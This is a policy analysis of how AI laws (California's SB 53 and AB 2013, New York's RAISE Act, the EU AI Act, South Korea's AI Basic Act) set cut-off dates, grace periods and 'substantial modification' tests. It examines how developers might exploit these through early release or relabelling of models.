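Developers must publish their criteria and can be fined for not following them. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a developer could choose a very lenient test from the start, such as a doubling of training compute, and follow it. It could also split a large update into several small ones, because neither Act specifies whether successive changes are counted together.

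Anthropic set a stricter test in its October 2024 safety policy, which predates SB 53. The policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning, so Anthropic could not have avoided an assessment for long by splitting up its updates.

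California's attorney general could argue in court that a developer's test is too lenient, since the duty to report comes from the Act, not the framework. But the Act gives a judge little guidance on how strict the test must be. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to several of the Act's definitions every year, but "substantially modified" isn't one of them. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish any test. New York's regulator can make rules to implement that state's Act and could presumably define "substantially modified" itself.

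Legislators who write their own definition can base it on compute, capability or risk. SB 1047 used compute, and would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The table compares how the three tests would probably treat four updates.

| Update | Compute test | Capability test | Risk test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
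| Small fine-tune that stops the model leaking private data | Not substantial | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Very large fine-tune for better translation | Substantial | Probably substantial | Probably not substantial |
| Small fine-tune that removes refusals to help with weapons | Not substantial | Probably not substantial | Substantial |
| New tools that let the model act on its own online, with no further training | Not substantial | Substantial if the tests include the tools | Probably substantial |

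A compute test is the easiest to apply, because the developer can work out the result before training starts. But it misses changes that make a model much more dangerous while using little compute, and it can cover compute-intensive changes that barely affect risk. A capability test comes closer to what legislators care about, but developers know the result only after training and can influence it by choosing the benchmarks. A risk test fits legislators' purpose best but depends most on the developer's own judgement.

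The best definition of a substantial update probably combines compute and risk. Any update that used more than a fixed amount of compute would count, and so would a smaller one that undermined the conclusions of the last risk assessment. Regulators could check the compute threshold, and the risk test would cover the third and fourth updates in the table.

### The safety-fix objection

Rules on modified versions can discourage developers from making their models safer. Suppose a model lost its EU grace period as soon as its provider changed it in any way, and in October 2025 a researcher found a prompt that made a legacy model reveal other users' data. The provider could fix this with a week of fine-tuning, but the fixed model would lose its grace period.

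Compliance work specific to one large model costs about €650,000, according to The Future Society's figures. Doing this work 22 months early would cost the provider a little over €100,000 extra at a 10 per cent discount rate. If the provider had planned to retire the model before August 2027, the extra cost would be the full €650,000, because it would otherwise have avoided the work.

The delay could do more harm than the cost. The Future Society assumed internal evaluations would take four months. If the provider had to finish them before releasing the fixed version, users could be exposed to the flaw for those four months. The rule would also burden conscientious providers most, since a careless one could ignore the flaw or change the model without telling anyone.

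Bushnell and Wolfram found mixed evidence that coal plant owners cut capital spending for fear of losing an exemption, which gives the objection some support. No study appears to have measured the same effect for AI models.

AI companies have other reasons to fix flaws, because flaws drive away customers and attract press attention. They can also fix many problems without changing the model, such as by adding a filter that blocks dangerous prompts. A strict rule would therefore favour filters even where retraining would work better. For open-weight models, filters are a poor substitute because users can remove them.

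The objection is convincing against a rule that ends the exemption after any change. None of the three laws has such a rule for models, although a very narrow reading of the EU grace period would come close. The objection is much weaker against a rule that ends the exemption only after a substantial change, and drafters can reduce the remaining problem in several ways.

Regulators can exempt changes that only correct a fault or close a security hole, as the EU does for medical devices. But developers often combine fixes with improvements. The exemption should not cover an update that closes a security hole but also makes the model much better at writing software. Excluding such updates gives developers a reason to release the fix separately, which would usually get it to users sooner. The exemption should also depend on what a change does rather than how the developer labels it, because fine-tuning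 for one purpose can alter a model's behaviour elsewhere.

A law could also let the model keep its exemption and require only a short supplementary report, in which the developer explains what changed and whether its earlier risk assessment still holds. The EU has a similar rule for training-content summaries. According to Clifford Chance, a provider that trains its model on additional data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. With a regular schedule, small fixes do not each need a separate report. For urgent fixes, a law could let the developer file the report up to 30 days after the fix. SB 53 has no such allowance for transparency reports, but few urgent fixes should count as substantial modifications.

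The most complete solution is not to exempt existing models, so that developers cannot lose an exemption by fixing them. In California, a developer that repairs a 2025 model has the same framework duties as before. If it has promised in its framework to fix serious flaws, it could be fined for leaving one unfixed. This solution works only if legislators are willing to cover existing models from the first day.

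### One model under three laws

A hypothetical Model C shows how much these choices matter. It took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and its developer has $2 billion in annual revenue. In each case, the developer releases the model the day before the law's date. About six months later, the developer adds 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP of post-training, which makes the model much better at writing software.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
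| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 | 1 August 2025 |
| Duties the next day | Framework and incident reporting cover Model C | The same, and the developer must have filed a disclosure statement | None that bind before August 2027 |
| What early release avoids | A transparency report at release | A transparency report at release | All model duties for two years |
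| Update | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2027 | 1 February 2026 |
| What the update requires | A transparency report, if substantial under the developer's own criteria | The same, unless the regulator has set a definition | Nothing before August 2027 |

In California, early release delays one report by six months if the developer's criteria treat the update as substantial. The update uses a quarter of the original compute, so a developer that reports only when compute doubles would publish nothing. In the EU, early release postpones every duty for both the original and the updated version.

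The possible penalties make the difference larger. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while the AI Act would allow a fine of up to $60 million for a company of this size. The developer therefore has much more to gain from releasing before the EU date than before the SB 53 date.

The developer would probably gain nothing by releasing Model C before New York's Act takes effect. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a developer subject to both Acts would already owe California a transparency report when it released the model on 31 December 2026.

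## Choosing the dates

A law on AI models needs a cut-off date that decides which models count as old, a date when the duties start, and usually a date when any relief for old models ends. Article 111(3) of the AI Act uses the same date for the cut-off and the start of the duties. A developer could therefore read the duties, finish a model and still release it in time to count as old.

### A cut-off in the past

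California separated the two dates in Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a law on training data enacted in September 2024. Developers of generative AI had until 1 January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data, but the duty, in section 3111 of the California Civil Code, covers systems released since 1 January 2022. AB 2013 does not use a compute threshold, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it has no minimum company size either.

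No developer could have released a system early to escape this law, because the cut-off was two years and nine months before its enactment. The law covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and nearly every other commercial chatbot.

Relabelling a new model as an update does not help a developer much either. The duty also applies to substantial modifications released since 2022, and the definitions in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* include the results of retraining and fine-tuning. A developer that had presented a 2025 model as an update to one from 2021 would still have owed a summary for the update.

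The drawback is that developers have to describe work they did years earlier. The summary that AB 2013 requires must address twelve topics, including the owners or sources of the data, the number of data points, and when the developer collected the data and first used it. Developers may give ranges and estimates, but the law has no exception for lost records. The European Commission, by contrast, excuses some gaps for legacy models. It is also unclear whether a developer must document a system that it withdrew in 2024. Documenting such a system would take effort and help few people.

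In practice, compliance seems to have been cheap. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted their disclosures by January 2026, and describes the disclosures as general, particularly OpenAI's. OpenAI used a single document for all its systems. A lookback would cost much more if developers had to evaluate each old model. At The Future Society's figure of about €650,000 per model, a company with ten old models would spend about €6.5 million, partly on models it was about to retire.

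### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general at the end of 2025. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague.

On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he objected that xAI relied on generalisations and hypotheticals.

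xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the duty remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI's constitutional claims will probably remain open whichever side wins.

Of the three claims, only the trade secrets claim depends much on the lookback date. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government has taken them depends partly on what their owner could reasonably expect. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that companies are free to refuse it. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) considers this argument weaker for past releases, because a company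 cannot go back and keep its 2023 model out of California. Sokhansanj agrees that the lookback could strengthen xAI's claim.

Even so, xAI's claim looks weak. Hattingh points out that AI regulation was just beginning when xAI made its investments, so the company could not reasonably have assumed that no rules would follow. AB 2013 was already law when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so xAI has little basis for claiming surprise about that model. xAI would also have to show that a high-level summary reveals a real trade secret, and two competitors had published their own summaries without apparent difficulty.

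If xAI wins because the law compels speech or is too vague, the ruling would also threaten similar disclosure laws that have no lookback. Drafters who want a lookback can reduce the trade-secret risk by letting developers redact sensitive details, as SB 53 does.

### Notice

Long notice gives developers time to prepare, but if the exemption covers every model released before the duties start, it also gives them time to release more exempt models. A developer with three months' notice might be unable to comply on time but could still rush out a nearly finished model. With a year, it could comfortably do the compliance work and also train another model before the cut-off. The AI Act's text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, almost 13 months before the duties for model providers began.

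The United States gave much shorter notice when it tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023. The rule used a threshold based on hardware performance instead of training compute. It covered data-centre chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992.

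According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, the Commerce Department released the rule on 17 October. It was due to take effect 30 days later. Fortune (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then.

Nvidia had six days, rather than the full 30, between the rule's release and its application. According to the company's filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*, the government informed Nvidia on 23 October that the requirements were effective immediately for the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) confirms that Nvidia disclosed this on 24 October.

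There is little evidence that officials brought the date forward to stop the early deliveries. Reuters (2023) reported that Nvidia gave no reason for the change and that the Commerce Department declined to comment. The press reports about the deliveries also came out about a week after the government acted. It is also unclear whether the change applied to everyone. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* describes the controls in general as having taken effect that Monday, but Nvidia's filing covers only its own products, and Intel was still reviewing the rules.

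Whatever the reason, bringing the date forward must have cut off most of any rush to ship, since chips that had not shipped by 23 October needed a licence. Few AI laws could be brought forward like this. US agencies normally have to publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but export controls are exempt. The European Commission has no power to bring forward a date in the AI Act. A sudden change is also hard on customers who have paid for something they can no longer receive.

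Legislators can avoid the dilemma by giving long notice of the duties while setting the cut-off on the day they publish the law. If the AI Act had given extra time only to models on the market before 12 July 2024, GPT-4o would still have had until August 2027. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all released in the summer of 2025 or shortly before, would have had to comply on 2 August 2025. That seems fair because their developers had the final text before releasing them, though not yet the Commission's guidelines.

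Setting the cut-off at publication in July 2024 would not have eliminated either strategy. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so developers could have guessed the approximate publication date and rushed to release models before it. Under the lifecycle rule, they could also have kept building on a pre-training run from before July 2024. But an older run is a worse foundation for a competitive model, so an earlier cut-off makes relabelling less attractive each year.

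### When the relief ends

Article 111 exempts existing products from marking AI-generated output for four months. Legacy models are exempt for two years, and existing high-risk systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, which may never happen.

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, postponing a €1 million compliance cost is worth about €31,000 over four months and €174,000 over two years. Avoiding it permanently is worth the full €1 million. The vendor of a high-risk system therefore has the most to gain from an early launch, if it can leave the design unchanged. A company selling recruitment software probably couldn't do that for long, because its customers expect improvements. The maker of an AI component in industrial equipment can do it more easily, and its position resembles that of the American coal plant owners.

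The short grace period for marking output, in Article 111(4), is the least open to abuse. The European Parliament and Council justified it as time for providers to adapt without disrupting the market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July 2026 as the publication date, nine days before the cut-off, although Parliament had adopted the text in June. A company could still have rushed to release an image generator on 1 August, but it would have gained only four months on one duty. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the deferral does not extend to the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots.

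### Moving the dates

In 2026, legislators moved the high-risk cut-off along with the postponed rules. This gave companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to launch stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, that qualify for the open-ended exemption.

For AI in regulated products, the amendment delayed the duties by one year but apparently extended the exemption by two. The original rules for these systems were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but the exemption covered only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Systems launched in the year between would have had to comply eventually, so the original Act in effect had a one-year lookback. The amended Act sets the cut-off at "the date of application of Chapter III". There are two such dates, and presumably each applies to its own kind of system. The cut-off for regulated products would then be 2 August 2028, the day their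 duties begin, so there would no longer be a lookback.

Legislators could have postponed the duties and left the cut-off at August 2026. Companies launching systems in 2027 would have had more time to prepare but no lasting exemption. Legislators did not change the 2 August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities to comply, so for stand-alone systems the time between the start of the rules and that deadline fell from four years to 32 months.

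The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement mainly on public bodies. Technical standards were late, and governments had not set up the authorities needed to supervise the rules. By that account, a company may have had good reason to wait, since complying without standards would have cost more.

But companies may still learn to wait if legislators postpone the rules. Suppose a company has €1 million of compliance work left. If it waits and legislators postpone the rules by 16 months, it saves about €119,000. If they don't, it has to rush and pays an extra €60,000. Leaving aside the risk of a fine, waiting saves money on average if the chance of postponement is more than about one in three. Each postponement makes the next seem more likely, and legislators may find it hard to enforce a deadline that most of the industry has missed.

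No study appears to have measured this effect for the AI Act, though the EU's repeated extensions for medical devices are a discouraging precedent. Companies that expect a delay also have less reason to release early, as some American trucking companies showed in 2026. Companies that do not believe in a date will neither prepare for it nor rush to release before it, so the two problems partly offset each other.

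### South Korea's delay in fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The law uses technical measures such as training compute to decide which advanced models have extra safety duties, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The government then promised a grace period of at least one year without investigations or fines, Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, adds that the grace period excludes exceptional cases.

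This leniency does not depend on when a company released its model. The same duties and temporary protection apply to a model from 2024 and one from March 2026, so a company gains no extra leniency by releasing a model early or relabelling it.

The drawback is that companies may ignore the law for longer. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-5.2 was late, which suggests that companies may delay compliance when duties apply without fines. The EU set a date on which fines would become possible, but Korea has said only that its leniency will last "at least one year", which should mean until late January 2027 or later. The lack of a fixed end date gives companies another reason to wait. Korea's fines are also small. A company that fails to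 label AI-generated content could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, which is unlikely to change a large developer's plans.

### Legal limits on retroactive rules

Suppose a legislature passes a documentation law in 2028. It could fine a developer for selling an undocumented model in 2025, when doing so was legal. Or it could require the developer to document that model by 2029 to keep selling it. Courts in the EU and the United States are much more tolerant of the second rule, because it applies to future sales.

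In *Racke* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice held that a measure normally may not take effect before its publication. It allowed an exception if the measure's purpose demands it and the measure respects people's legitimate expectations. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits retroactive criminal penalties. But EU legislators can apply new rules to the future effects of existing situations. A company cannot object merely because it expected the law to stay the same; it normally needs a specific assurance from an EU institution.

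The EU could therefore probably have covered every existing model from August 2025. Shortening the grace period now would be harder, because developers could argue that the Act itself gave them until 2027. The Commission's published reading of the lifecycle rule may have created similar expectations about updated models.

The US Constitution also bans retroactive criminal laws. For civil laws, the Supreme Court explained in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts presume a federal statute is not retroactive unless Congress clearly intended it to be. California's courts apply a similar presumption to state law, and the legislature made its intent clear by writing 2022 into AB 2013. Due process is a weak limit on economic laws because a legislature usually needs only a rational purpose.

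xAI also cites *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). In that case the Supreme Court refused to let the government make a company that had left coal mining in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices considered the charge a taking, and a fifth found it unconstitutional on other grounds. But Eastern faced a bill of many millions of dollars for jobs that had ended decades earlier. A duty to describe the training data of a chatbot that is still on sale is far less severe, unless the description itself destroys something valuable.

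So the law leaves drafters a lot of room. They should be most careful when they require developers to reveal or destroy something, and when they have already promised not to interfere with it. Hattingh warns that settled expectations of secrecy make it hard for regulators to change transparency rules later, which is a reason not to exempt existing models for many years.

### What a grace period is for

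Companies need to know which rules apply to products they have already built, which is a good argument for announcing clear dates in advance. Supporters of grace periods often appeal to this need for legal certainty, but a law that covers every model from a known date provides just as much certainty without treating old models leniently.

Missing guidance is a stronger reason for delay, but Model B's provider had to work with the same late guidelines as Model A's. If guidance is late, the fair response is to postpone the duties or the fines for everyone.

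Lost training data justifies a permanent exemption from a few duties, regardless of when the model was released, because a grace period would not recover the data.

The best reason to treat existing models differently from unreleased ones is that people already depend on them. If a provider had to withdraw a model on the day the duties began, its customers' products could stop working. A grace period gives the provider time to comply without interrupting service. Four to twelve months would probably be enough for most duties. The case for two years is weak because many commercial models last little longer than that.

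The scores in the table are judgements. "Good" under early release or relabelling means that developers gain little from that strategy.

| Choice of date | Early release | Relabelling | Fairness | Administrative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt existing products until their design changes, as in Article 111(2) | Poor: the saving may be permanent | Fair: a significant change ends the exemption | Poor: newcomers compete with exempt products | High: regulators must judge each change |
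| Two years for existing models, as in Article 111(3) | Fair: the cost is mostly postponed | Poor under the lifecycle rule | Fair: protects customers, but also rewards last-minute releases | Medium: providers must prove release dates and training history |
| Four months for existing products, as in Article 111(4) | Good | Good: the advantage soon ends | Good, if four months is enough to comply | Low |
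| Cut-off years before enactment, as in AB 2013 | Good: nobody can go back and release earlier | Good, because substantial updates are covered | Fair: developers released without knowing the duty | Low for general summaries, high for evaluations |
| Cut-off on publication, with duties starting a year later | Good, unless developers predict the publication date | Fair: old pre-training runs still qualify | Good: later developers knew the text | Medium: the same proof of dates and training history |
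| All models covered on the same day, after long notice | Good | Good | Good, if guidance is ready | High at the start, when every model is due at once |
| No fines for anyone at first, as in South Korea | Good | Good | Fair: companies that comply promptly bear costs that others avoid | Low at first |
| Start postponed and cut-off moved with it, as for high-risk systems | Poor: companies get a second chance to qualify | Fair, as in Article 111(2) | Poor: companies that prepared on time lose their advantage | High: more exempt products to track |
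| Start brought forward after announcement, as for Nvidia's chips | Good, if the change is a surprise | No effect | Poor: companies and customers relied on the first date | Low for regulators, high for companies |
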